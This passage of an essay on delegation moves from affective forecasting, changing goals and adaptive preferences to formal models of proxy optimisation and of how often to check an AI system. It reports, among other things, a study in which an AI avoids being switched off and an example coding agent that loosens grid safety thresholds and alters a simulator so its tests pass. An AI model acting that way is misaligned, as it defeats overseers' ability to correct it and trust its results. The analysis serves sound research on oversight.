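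The clearer question removed about two thirds of the error among students with disappointing grades. The housing study also asked about overall happiness, but some of its students may have predicted how they would feel about the house instead. The averages don't show whether students answered this different question or wrongly predicted their overall happiness.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). "Impact bias" is their name for the tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings. Most of their objections concerned a meta-analysis of 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had published alongside the experiments. They said it left out contrary findings, misclassified some studies and merged conditions meant to have opposite effects. They also suggested that the extra questions in the exam study had stopped students from concentrating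 on the grade by reminding them of the rest of their lives.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that both extra questions were about the grade, and that the students who got them did not expect to think about it any less. That seems a good answer, but the dispute over the meta-analysis is harder to judge because it depends on how individual studies are coded. For studies in which people reported their feelings about a particular event after a delay, Levine and colleagues put the average overestimate at 0.37 standard deviations, and Wilson and Gilbert put it at 0.53. Neither side denies that people overestimate how much an event will change their mood in general, and that is the forecast someone relies on when she chooses a house in order to be happier.

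Levine and colleagues also point out that people can be right to care about something that has little effect on their general mood. Years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only on the rare occasions when they think about it, and otherwise feel much as they did before. They still have good reason to keep their other children from playing in traffic. Average mood is an imperfect proxy for what people have reason to want.

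### Ends that change as their costs appear

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that the ordinary pursuit of a goal can show a person that it is mistaken before she has put all her effort into it. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he uses the term *end-in-view* for a result that a person anticipates and uses to direct what she is doing now. People form ends-in-view when something is wrong with their situation, and an end-in-view is good if acting on it would put the trouble right. A physician, for example, examines the patient, finds out what is wrong and works out what recovery would mean in this case, rather than starting from an ideal of perfect health. Further examination may change her mind.

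On this view, nobody can judge an end apart from the means to it. Dewey illustrates the point with Charles Lamb's comic essay "A Dissertation upon Roast Pig". A boy in ancient China accidentally burns down his father's cottage with a litter of pigs inside. He burns his fingers on one of the pigs, puts them in his mouth and becomes the first person to taste crackling. After that, the family burns down the cottage every time the sow has a litter. The neighbours find out why and start burning down their own houses, until a sage discovers that a pig can be cooked without burning down a house.

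Dewey observes that if the value of ends were independent of means, there would be nothing ridiculous about burning down houses to roast pork. The villagers wanted roast pork and got it. Their method looks absurd only when someone considers the lost houses and compares the method with other ways of cooking.

The story supports only half of Dewey's view, though. The villagers want pork both before and after the sage's discovery, so only their method improves. They presumably also wanted to keep their houses all along, so that was an unstated condition rather than a new goal. Dewey's bolder claim is that the goal itself should remain open to revision. A couple who start planning a large wedding in January fit that claim better. They get prices from caterers, their relatives begin to quarrel about the seating, and by March they would rather have supper for twenty and put the money toward a flat.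 They really did want the large wedding at first, but they changed their minds once they knew what it would take.

They could change their minds because they learned about the costs one at a time, while they could still cancel. If they had given a planner the guest list and the money in January, they would have learned about most of these costs in June, after paying them.

### Learning what is worth wanting

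A person can learn that a goal is not worth pursuing from what she has to give up for it, but she cannot learn from this what to pursue instead. Elijah Millgram argues in *Practical Induction* (1997) that people learn what to pursue from experience too. He thinks they reason from particular experiences of things as good or bad to general conclusions about what matters, much as they reason from observed cases to general beliefs. Instrumentalists, whom he argues against, hold that reasoning can only work out how to get what a person already wants. For Millgram, pleasure is important as evidence that something is worth having, and need not be what the person is after.

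Suppose a man joins a choir to meet people. He makes no friends there, but he notices that he looks forward to the evenings when the choir works through difficult music, and after a few months he concludes that singing well is worth his time. An instrumentalist could always describe this as finding a way to satisfy a broader desire he had from the start, perhaps for enjoyable evenings, but that description leaves out what he learned. A desire for enjoyable evenings would not have given him a reason to choose a choir over a chess club. Millgram adds that people often find themselves in circumstances their existing desires don't cover, and that someone who could not acquire new desires from experience would do badly there.

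Gilbert is less hopeful that people learn from experience. In an interview that the philosopher Peter Singer excerpts in *New Podcast Release*, Gilbert says that people have not become better at predicting what will make them happy, and that attempts to train them have failed or worked only in narrow areas. He recommends asking someone who has already had the experience. In one of his experiments, young women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw the man's photograph and a list of his interests, while others learned only how the last woman to meet him had rated the conversation. The second group predicted much more accurately.

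This conflicts with Millgram less than it seems to, because most forecasting errors are about how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert find that people usually predict correctly whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, particularly if they have had similar experiences. So the man in the choir can learn that singing is good even if he can't predict how happy it will make him next year.

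A more serious difficulty is that people's liking for a thing may come from something other than the thing itself. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) describes a "psychological immune system" that softens bad news by explaining it away. In one study, people who had failed to get a desirable job felt less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had turned them down than if a team had, because one person's judgment is easier to dismiss. These defences work best when people do not notice them, as when a former partner comes to seem less suitable after a break-up.

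The defences are also stronger when people can't undo an outcome. Shoppers are often happier with a sweater they can't return than with one they can, although they will pay more to shop where returns are easy. If the same holds for delegated work, people will tend to like a finished, irreversible result more than it deserves. Wilson and Gilbert suggest that employees who are surprised to be happy after an unwelcome transfer may credit the guiding hand of God rather than their own adjustment. Someone who asked for the wrong thing might similarly credit her delegate's good judgement, and ask for the same thing again.

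### Correction or drift

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes declares them sour and walks off. On a careless reading of Dewey he is a model of good sense, because he has found out what his end would cost and revised it. The political theorist Jon Elster took a different view in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He uses the fox to stand for *adaptive preferences*, which are preferences that have shrunk, without the person's noticing, to fit what she can get. (Strictly, the fox in the fable changes his opinion of the grapes and not his taste in fruit, but Elster is interested in the second kind of change.)

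Whether a pursuit has drifted depends on what the person would reject. If her goal has changed along the way, it is not obvious whether to go by what she would have rejected at the start or what she would reject now. The fox is an easy case. A harder one is a woman who takes up medicine for the status, comes to love research and ends up in a poorly paid, low-status laboratory job. Most people would say that she found out what was worth doing, though her younger self might say that she had failed.

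One way to tell correction from drift is to ask whether the person changed her goal because she learned more about it. The fox has not tasted the grapes, so he has learned nothing about their flavour, and his change rightly counts as drift. A fox who said that the grapes were probably delicious but not worth another hour of jumping would rightly pass the test. The researcher also passes, because she could not have known at eighteen what it is like to work on a problem for months and solve it.

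But information can change a desire without correcting it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard noted that someone who vividly pictured her companions' digestive systems might no longer want to dine with them. She would know more, or at least have the facts more clearly in mind, but her original wish was not a mistake. The criterion needs a way to pick out the information that bears on whether something is worth wanting, and people who disagree about what is worth wanting will choose different information.

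It has even more trouble with the experiences that L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), calls transformative. They teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, and they also change what she cares about most. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman who planned before the birth to spend her thirties travelling for work has no wish to a year later. She now knows what it is like to be this child's mother, but she gained that knowledge together with an attachment that would have changed her priorities anyway. Nobody can give her the knowledge without the attachment to test which of them changed her mind.

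Another possibility is to count a change as correction only if the person would endorse it both before and after it happens. This also rules out the fox's change of mind, since at the start he wanted the grapes and would have despised the excuse. But it allows what Elster calls character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to stop wanting what she can't have. A fox who decided to lose his taste for grapes, and succeeded, would approve of the change before and after.

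However, the researcher fails this requirement if at eighteen she would have looked down on the life she now has. A judgment based on her early ignorance would then override everything she later learned. Someone could answer that her younger self should judge only after hearing what her older self knows, but then the judgment depends on information again, with all the difficulties that involves.

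With parenthood, feedback fails for a different reason. Paul imagines people deciding whether to become vampires, when every vampire is delighted with the change and recommends it. Their recommendation is weak evidence, because becoming a vampire causes the delight. Parents are usually glad to have the children they have, and many people who remain childless become glad of that. If each outcome leads people to approve of it, their approval afterwards can't show which was better, and beforehand they don't know enough to approve or object.

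It also matters how far apart the two standpoints are. A lawyer who takes on slightly less principled work each year may approve of every step both just before and just after she takes it, yet at twenty-five she would have been appalled by what she does at fifty. Feedback along the way does not protect her, because she judges each step by standards that the previous steps have changed. A record of what she once thought she would never do might help.

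Elster looks at how the change came about. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, through a process he neither chose nor noticed. This suggests testing his indifference by lowering the branch. If the fox then eats, his indifference depended on the obstacle, but if he sniffs at the grapes and leaves them, he may really have lost interest. Elster expects that preferences people form by trying the alternatives will survive such a test better than adaptive ones.

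Suppose the researcher discovered her love of research a month after failing to get a post in surgery. The rejection might have changed her mind, rather than the research. She can't tell which by introspection, because the defences Wilson and Gilbert describe work outside her awareness. Her response to an offer of the surgical post would be better evidence, provided the offer came soon. After ten years in a laboratory, she might turn it down because she had lost her surgical skills.

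Even a complete history would not always decide the matter. The grapes might really be sour, in which case the fox reached a true conclusion by a bad process. The history is also hard to classify in the case of parenthood. No obstacle blocked the mother's earlier plans and nobody manipulated her. She changed through close experience of parenthood, which is how Millgram thinks people ought to learn. But a person who tries an addictive drug and comes to want it above everything else has also changed through close experience of the drug. Most people would call the mother's change healthy and the addict's a disaster because they think a child is worth loving and the drug is not worth the harm it does. Looking at history was meant to avoid having to make that judgment first.

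Gilbert would tell a woman deciding whether to have a child to ask parents. But in the same interview he reports that people are less happy from moment to moment when they are with their children, and that thinking about their children makes them happy. The answer she gets therefore depends on what she asks, as it did in the forecasting studies. Paul objects that even accurate reports describe people whom parenthood has already changed, and the woman is deciding whether to become one of them. Paul suggests that she choose according to whether she wants to discover what that life and its new preferences would be like, which lets her decide without forecasting her own satisfaction. But if discovery is all she wants, having the child will give her that however it turns out, and nothing she learns afterwards could show that she chose wrongly.

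## A mathematical model of asking once and asking repeatedly

Suppose a person's goal is sound and does not change, and the only fault is that her request leaves out part of what she wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this situation mathematically. The model lets us calculate how much she loses by asking once and waiting, and how much of that loss she avoids by checking progress along the way and changing her request.

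Their example is a website that recommends posts or videos. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement quality. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so beyond a certain point the system can raise these two only by reducing the other two. At first this is a good trade, because the site has plenty of diversity and well-being and earns little. But the system keeps reducing diversity and well-being after they have become scarce, because neither is part of the goal it was given.

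### The model in symbols

Each thing the person cares about is an *attribute*. The state of the world is a list of numbers *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), one for each attribute, and higher numbers are better. Attribute *i* has a lower bound *b*ᵢ. The *utility* *U*(*s*) measures how good a state is by the person's own standards, so it represents her goal. The delegate can reach only states that satisfy the *resource constraint* *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. Both *U* and *C* increase whenever any single attribute increases, so improving anything the person values uses up some of the resource.

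Her request is a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, where *J* < *L*. The delegate changes the state continuously and eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the delegate does this.

The last definition is the *sensitivity* of an attribute:

sensitivity of *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

The numerator is the rate at which utility rises as attribute *i* alone rises, and the denominator is the rate at which raising *i* uses up the resource. Sensitivity is therefore the utility gained per unit of resource when the delegate puts a little more into that attribute. Moving resources from an attribute with low sensitivity to one with high sensitivity makes the person better off.

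For the website, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let *U* be the sum of the four attributes and require their squares to total at most 100, so *C*(*s*) = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + *s*₄² − 100. The sensitivity of each attribute is then 1/(2*s*ᵢ), which is high when the site has little of that attribute.

Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) for revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being (these numbers are not from the paper). The squares sum to 100, and *U* is 16. The system raises revenue and engagement quality by 1 a week each. Diversity and well-being stay equal to each other and fall just enough to keep the sum of the squares at 100.

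| Week | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy (sum of the first two) | Utility *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.8 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Half a day later | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, a small amount of the resource adds seven times as much utility when it goes to revenue as when it goes to well-being (the sensitivities are 1/2 and 1/14). At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 1/10 and no trade can raise utility, so 20 is the highest utility the site can reach. By week 6 the sensitivities have swapped, and each further trade lowers utility.

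A person who examines all four attributes every week can stop the system at the peak. If she can tell only whether things are better or worse than last week, she stops it at week 5, half a point below the peak. If she first looks after six weeks, the whole gain is gone. Someone who sees only the proxy watches it rise from 2 to 14.1 and never learns of the loss, even if she checks every hour.

The damage also accelerates, even though the proxy rises at a constant rate. Diversity and well-being each fall by 0.2 points in the first week and 2.7 in the sixth, then lose their last point in half a day.

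### The cost of a single request

In the table, the unmentioned attributes end at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally (Theorem 1) that if the delegate's work settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. If one were above its bound, the delegate could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise the proxy. This need not be a disaster, since the lower bound might be tolerable and the gains large.

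Their main result, Theorem 2, gives the condition under which pursuing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level or below, however low, if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This happens exactly when, for every level of utility, the states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and have at least that utility form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that moving the world far enough in any one direction always leads to states that are either impossible or worse than the given level. The result does not depend on which attributes the person mentions or on how the delegate works.

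The website example cannot illustrate an unlimited loss, because negative amounts also use up the resource (the square of −3 is 9), so pushing anything below zero gains nothing. An example in the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) works better. A person values happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, so *U* = *x* + *y*, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. She asks the delegate only for happiness. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the delegate ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If beauty could fall to −100, the delegate would give up those hundred units to raise happiness by less than a tenth of a unit, to about 4.32, and utility would end near −96.

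Neth uses the same example to criticise the theorem. With the lower bound at 0, a person who starts at (2, 2) has a utility of 4 and ends slightly better off, at 4.25, while someone who starts at (3, 3) has a utility of 6 and ends worse off. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether a proxy leaves a person worse off than at the start. The condition is also too strict, because it rules out any utility function with a floor, yet a bad request can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

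He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance: some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum now, and every reachable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, Theorem 1 implies that the delegate eventually leaves the person worse off than she began. The condition seems to describe many real situations plausibly, and it requires only that she can rank states from better to worse. But it is slightly stronger than the argument needs. In the website example, a site with no well-being could still reach a utility of 17.3, above the starting 16, if it kept the other three attributes in balance. A site with neither diversity nor well-being could reach only 14.1. The condition therefore fails for each attribute alone, but the loss still occurs because the system sacrifices both.

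### The gain from asking again

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person act at regular intervals. Each time, she sees the full state up to that moment and can keep the request, replace it or switch the delegate off. These results also assume that *U* and *C* are smooth, that *U* is concave, so extra amounts of an attribute don't bring increasing returns, and that the constraint function *C* is convex.

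These powers alone are not enough. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), a careless system could raise revenue, the proxy, from 1 to 1.01 while letting well-being fall from 7 to 1, which would reduce utility from 16 to about 10. Nothing so far limits how quickly this can happen, so the person may be too late however soon she checks. It follows that if she wants the best guarantee against the worst possible delegate, she must switch it off immediately and gain nothing (Proposition 3).

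Assuming that the delegate is *efficient* gives a better guarantee. An efficient delegate reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as its gain on the proxy requires, so no other reachable state would do as well on the proxy while disturbing the world less. The system in the table is efficient, but it still went past the peak.

Under Theorem 3, the person should ask such a delegate to improve the *J* attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities, valuing them as she really does and treating the others as fixed at their current levels. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any improvement in this proxy also improves utility. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality have the highest sensitivities, so the designers' request was right at first, but the same request was wrong after week 4.

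Because the guarantee is local, it limits how fast the delegate can move the state between checks (Proposition 4). If the delegate moves the state at a speed of at most *ε* and the person checks every *δ* units of time, the state moves at most *εδ* between checks. Each interval leaves her better off as long as this distance stays inside the neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood extends a distance *r* in every direction, she must check at least once every *r*/*ε* units of time, so a delegate that works twice as fast needs checking twice as often.

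Another approach is to forbid the delegate from changing anything she has not mentioned. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility (Proposition 2). But the site at (1, 1, 7, 7) has no spare resource, so a system that had to keep diversity and well-being at 7 could not raise its total for revenue and engagement quality.

Combining the two approaches works much better. In Proposition 5, the person repeatedly mentions only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the delegate trades these against each other while holding everything else fixed. The state then converges to the best possible one. On the website this takes two requests, each naming only two of the four attributes she cares about. She first mentions revenue and well-being, and the system moves from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 7, 5), where utility is 18. She then mentions engagement quality and diversity, and it reaches (5, 5,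 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding everything else fixed is hard in practice, since the delegate would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

### How often to check

The safe interval shrinks as the site approaches its best state, because the same request has less room left to help. On the path in the table, a person who last checked at week 0 has six weeks before utility falls back to the level she saw then. She has 4.8 weeks from week 1, 3.4 from week 2, 1.8 from week 3, and none from the peak. She therefore needs to check more often just when the reports have been good for a month.

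All these intervals shrink in proportion if the delegate speeds up. A system a thousand times faster would use up the first six weeks in about an hour, which quantifies Wiener's worry about partners who work on different time scales.

Some recent models have the same structure. In *Minimal Oversight* (2026), the longest expected time a chain of AI systems can run without human intervention is a safety buffer divided by the rate of drift. When the movement is mostly random, the steps partly cancel out, so typical times grow with the square of the buffer instead.

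Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, add the cost of checking. They studied a company whose AI system interviews job applicants, and they treat changes in its reliability that the company has no record of as random. If each check costs *c*, the unrecorded changes have a variance of *q* per week and *κ* measures how costly it is to be wrong about the system, the best interval between checks is approximately

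*h** = √(2*c* / *κq*)

when the checks themselves are precise. If *c* is 8 and *κq* is 1, the company should check every four weeks. If *q* is four times as large, it should check every two. The interval falls more slowly than in Proposition 4 because the company is balancing expense against risk and does not demand a guaranteed improvement. From 2,611 scored interviews, Zhang and Esposito estimate that a reading of this system's reliability goes out of date after about five weeks. They warn that the figure is imprecise, because it rests on a small number of sudden changes.

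A person may also have to decide when to use a fixed number of checks. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an AI agent that writes a long document in stages. The agent doesn't know everything the person wants, and its error grows with the number of stages since her last review. If reviews take her no effort, the best plan spaces them almost evenly. If each review takes more effort than the one before, because she has more to read, the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow.

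This differs from the shrinking intervals on the website because the two models make different assumptions about what happens after a check. In Luo and Ding's model, a late review restores as much accuracy as an early one. On the website, a check near the peak that leaves the request unchanged restores nothing, because pursuing that request further can achieve little. A person who expects to refine the same piece of work should therefore check early, while one who keeps increasing a single measure should check more often as it rises.

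Luo and Ding tested their principle with language models playing the agent, the reviewer and the judge. In one experiment, the agent built ten web pages, each in ten stages. Pages with no review averaged 4.36 out of 10. Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 raised the average to 7.74, and reviews after stages 2, 5 and 8 raised it to 7.56, a difference well within the margin of error. Reviews after stages 7, 8 and 9 gave 6.58, although the reviewer examined more than twice as much finished work as on the first schedule. When the agent wrote 40 literature reviews instead, three reviews of its work raised the score from 3.93 to about 5, and their timing made little difference. The experiments support reviewing at some point much more strongly than any exact schedule. In both, the reviewer was a machine that had the full specification.

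Regular checking may also leave a permanent shortfall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment, meaning how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want, as a proportion that drift lowers and human checking raises. With no checking, alignment decays exponentially toward zero. With constant checking, it settles at *T*/(*T* + *D*), where *T* is the checking effort and *D* is the pressure to drift, so it stays below 1 for any finite effort as long as there is some pressure. Alignment settles at one half when effort equals the pressure, and at three quarters when effort is three times the pressure.

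### Seeing, judging and intervening

The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sees every attribute, including those she left out of her request. Neth objects that people use proxies mainly because they cannot measure everything they care about. If the designers could measure community well-being each week, they could have put it in the request.

The objection is strong for the website, where well-being is missing because it is hard to measure. It is weaker when a person left something out because she did not think of it or because listing everything would take too long. The woman driving to dinner in the first section could see the flood, although she would never have listed it among her conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give both kinds of reason for incomplete requests, and repeated asking helps much less when the missing thing is hard to measure.

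To follow Theorem 3, the person must also know which attributes matter most at the margin, which is a lot to ask. Neth suggests a more modest rule for someone who knows only whether things are getting better or worse. She stops when they get worse, makes a better proxy if she can, and starts again. In the website example, she loses half a point this way. The rule does not guarantee that she reaches the best state or even gains anything, since a bad proxy can do harm from the start. She may also blame the delegate for a decline with another cause, or miss a decline whose effects take time to appear.

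Some reviewers can't reliably apply even the modest rule of stopping when the work gets worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Reviewers also differ in how strictly they score. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two reviewers of the same interviews gave scores 0.79 standard deviations apart. When the stricter one joined, the average scores stopped rising although the system was still improving, so a manager following the rule might have stopped too early.

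It must also be possible to intervene, and intervening must help. Zhang and Esposito prove that if a company cannot change its repairs in response to what a check reveals, the check has no value, however accurate it is. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, repair is always possible. A person who finds the site at (7, 7, 1, 1) can ask for more diversity and well-being, and the system can take it back to (5, 5, 5, 5). In a real community, however, members who have left may not return when the recommendations improve.

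The delegate might also prevent her from intervening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention this danger but leave it outside their theorems. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI system that shares the person's goal exactly but knows things she does not. It shows that the best joint strategy sometimes has the system avoid being switched off, even when she is perfectly rational. Roughly, if the system knows that an alarming step is harmless and she would stop it because she doesn't know this, then preventing her from stopping it serves their shared goal. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the system defer to her less. So a person who cannot see the full state may also lose the ability to intervene, even with a well-meaning delegate.

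### Complete lists and very capable delegates

Naming every attribute at the start is not enough to avoid these problems if the request gets the trade-offs wrong, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider delegates that value everything the person values, though perhaps in different proportions. Such a delegate ends at a state where it cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. Any such state, however little the person likes it, can result from some request that names all the attributes.

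If the website's designers mention all four attributes but count a unit of revenue as worth a hundred units of anything else, the system ends near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Utility there is about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 they got by leaving two attributes out. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such requests exist, and they don't estimate how likely a designer is to choose one.

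In their simplest example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. The people in charge give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to diverting one or the other, and 0 to diverting both, which causes a crash. The system gives the first three outcomes the same values but gives the crash a value of 1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person also relies on the state changing gradually, so that she sees trouble coming if she checks often enough. Here the system goes from an acceptable state to the worst one by setting the switches, so the people in charge get no warning however often they check the trains.

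*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) asks how much a designer would have to tell a very capable AI system at the start to make a single fixed objective safe. A consequentialist objective, as the paper uses the term, scores only outcomes, whatever actions led to them. The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and passing grades on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less capable agent acting at random would probably do little harm, because its changes to the software would hardly ever be accepted.

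They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. One is a system that acts without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. The other is a system that knows the world thoroughly but pursues an arbitrary objective. In the cases that concern them, the second does far worse than the first. An outcome counts as catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold *V* set between the two. Their Theorem 1 then gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain about what the designer wants:

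bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V* ‖ *v*)

Here *v* is slightly more than the average value of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart *V* and *v* are when treated as probabilities. The first factor depends on *p*, the best average chance that a capable system has of bringing about any one outcome. If *p* is tiny, knowing one good outcome is of little use because it will probably be unattainable, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

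How hard the minimum is to meet depends on the values of *p*, *V* and *v*. If *V* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.001, the second factor is about 4 bits. With *p* at one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a large company could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues think the true figure is far higher. They suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

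Their proof also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another, so an agent that learned that one blackout was terrible would learn nothing about the next. They extend the theorem to a world where the agent generalises perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. The size of the requirement therefore depends heavily on how far a system can generalise from people's judgements, which the theorem does not determine.

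Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even very little information about the designer's wishes is enough for some objective to do better than acting blindly, provided that the system pursues it only weakly. In the website example, the incomplete request was likewise useful for four weeks but harmful if the system went on to the end. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable level of effort exists, so a designer who cannot observe the results still has to guess what that level is.

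They expect that updating the objective during the work would do better than fixing it at the start. The designer could respond to what she sees the agent do, and the agent could ask her about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from its surroundings what she wants. They prove nothing about this case and leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

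## Feedback that arrives late or is misread

A person who keeps updating her request can still do harm if she responds to outdated information. Even if she sees a problem and has the time and full power to fix it, she may make it worse by forgetting the corrections she has already made.

Suppose a woman steps into a shower that is 10 degrees too cold. At each step, she turns the tap far enough to remove 80% of the error she feels. If the water responds at once, the error runs 10, 2, 0.4. If the water needs an extra step to travel through the pipe, the error runs 10, 10, 2, −6, −7.6, −2.8, 3.3, where negative numbers mean the water is too hot. The temperature still settles, but slowly, with the swings shrinking by about a tenth per step.

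She makes her mistake when the error is 10 for the second time. She has already turned the tap enough to add 8 degrees, but the warmer water is still in the pipe. Feeling no change, she adds another 8, for a total of 16 degrees when the water needed only 10. With two extra steps of delay, she makes three such turns before she feels the first. The error then runs 10, 10, 10, 2, −6, −14, −15.6, −10.8, 0.4, 12.9, 21.5, and the swings keep growing. The numbers would be the same if the water responded at once but she felt its temperature late.

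In symbols, *e*ₜ is the error at step *t*, *k* is the fraction she corrects and *d* is the number of extra steps of delay:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ − *k* *e*ₜ₋d

The error dies away only if *k* is positive and below 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)). This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten. A correction of 80% therefore works with no delay or a one-step delay, but not with a two-step delay.

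If a person sees her error without delay and corrects by twice its size, an error of 10 becomes −10, then 10 again, forever. Any smaller correction brings her closer each time. If she sees the error one step late, correcting by its full size is already too much, and the error cycles through 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0. If she sees it two steps late, she makes three corrections for the original error before she sees the effect of the first, so correcting by more than a third of the error each time overshoots. A small overshoot still dies out, but if she corrects by more than 0.62 of the error, each overshoot is larger than the last and in the opposite direction.

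Checking more often does not fix this problem. If the woman with one step of delay feels the water and adjusts the tap twice as often, the same pipe now holds two steps' worth of water. Her limit falls from 1 to 0.62, so the water temperature no longer settles when she makes 80% corrections, as it did before.

She could correct more gently. If she corrects a quarter of the error each time, with one step of delay, the error runs 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9 and the temperature never overshoots. Or she could account for the changes still in the pipe. At the second 10, she would remember that 8 degrees are on their way, treat the water as 2 degrees too cold and turn the tap up by only 1.6. The error would then run 10, 10, 2, 0.4, the same as with no delay except for one extra step at the start. But to do this she has to know about the delay in the pipe and remember her earlier corrections.

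### Orders already placed

In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman (1989) tested whether people keep count in this way. He put 49 people in charge of a simulated industry that makes capital goods, such as machines. Some were MIT students, many with extensive training in economics and control theory. Others were professional economists, scientists and business executives, including several company presidents.

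In each of 36 two-year periods, participants decided only how much new capital to order. Their goal was to keep the industry's capacity equal to the production its customers required, and their score was the average gap between the two. The screen always showed the value of every variable, participants could call up a graph of everything that had happened so far, and they had no time limit. They did not know in advance that customers would order 450 units in each of the first two periods and 500 in every period after that.

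New capital arrived late, and even later when the factories were overstretched. The industry also had to build its own machines, so ordering more capacity added to the demand on existing capacity. The best response was to order heavily right after the change, then cut back while the shortage was at its worst. This restored balance in five periods and scored 19.

The participants' average score was 591, or 432 without one person who scored 8,229. The best score was 78. Only four participants regained balance before the end. One typical participant ordered heavily when customers' orders rose, which happened only once, and ordered more as the backlog grew. Lasting balance required a capacity of about 556 units (500 for customers and a tenth of that capacity for replacements), but this participant's capacity passed 1,600. The participant then ordered nothing while the surplus wore out over 24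 simulated years, let capacity fall too far and began a second cycle.

Sterman found that a simple rule described most people's orders well:

orders = replacements + *a* × (capital wanted − capital in place) + *b* × (orders wanted in the pipeline − orders already placed)

*a* measures how strongly a person reacts to a shortage, and *b* measures how much she allows for capital that is on its way. If *b* is zero, she keeps reordering the same machines until the first ones arrive, like the woman at the tap. The rule accounted for 85% of the variation in the pooled orders. In 27 of the 49 trials, the estimate of *b* was zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that most participants gave too little weight to orders already placed. Sterman concludes that they ignored these orders, but with only 36 decisions per person, the estimates could have missed a small allowance.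 People with a larger *a* and a smaller *b* also tended to score worse, as expected from the arithmetic of delay.

Sterman then ran the rule, with the participants' average values of *a* and *b*, in a version of the simulation where orders no longer affected demand or delivery times. The rule restored balance quickly and without swings. It would suit a small firm whose purchases hardly affect the market, but the participants were running the whole industry. Many were confused when ordering more seemed to widen the shortage, and shocked when demand collapsed just as they caught up. They attributed both events to changes in the outside world, although they had caused them themselves.

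### Side effects

Sterman's task combined delay with side effects. Diehl (1989) tried to separate them in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*. Thirteen MIT students adjusted a factory's production to keep its inventory on target while sales varied at random. In some trials, production itself raised or lowered sales, weakly or strongly, either at once or after two or four periods. Diehl told the students the strength and delay of this side effect before each trial. Nine of them finished all 13 trials.

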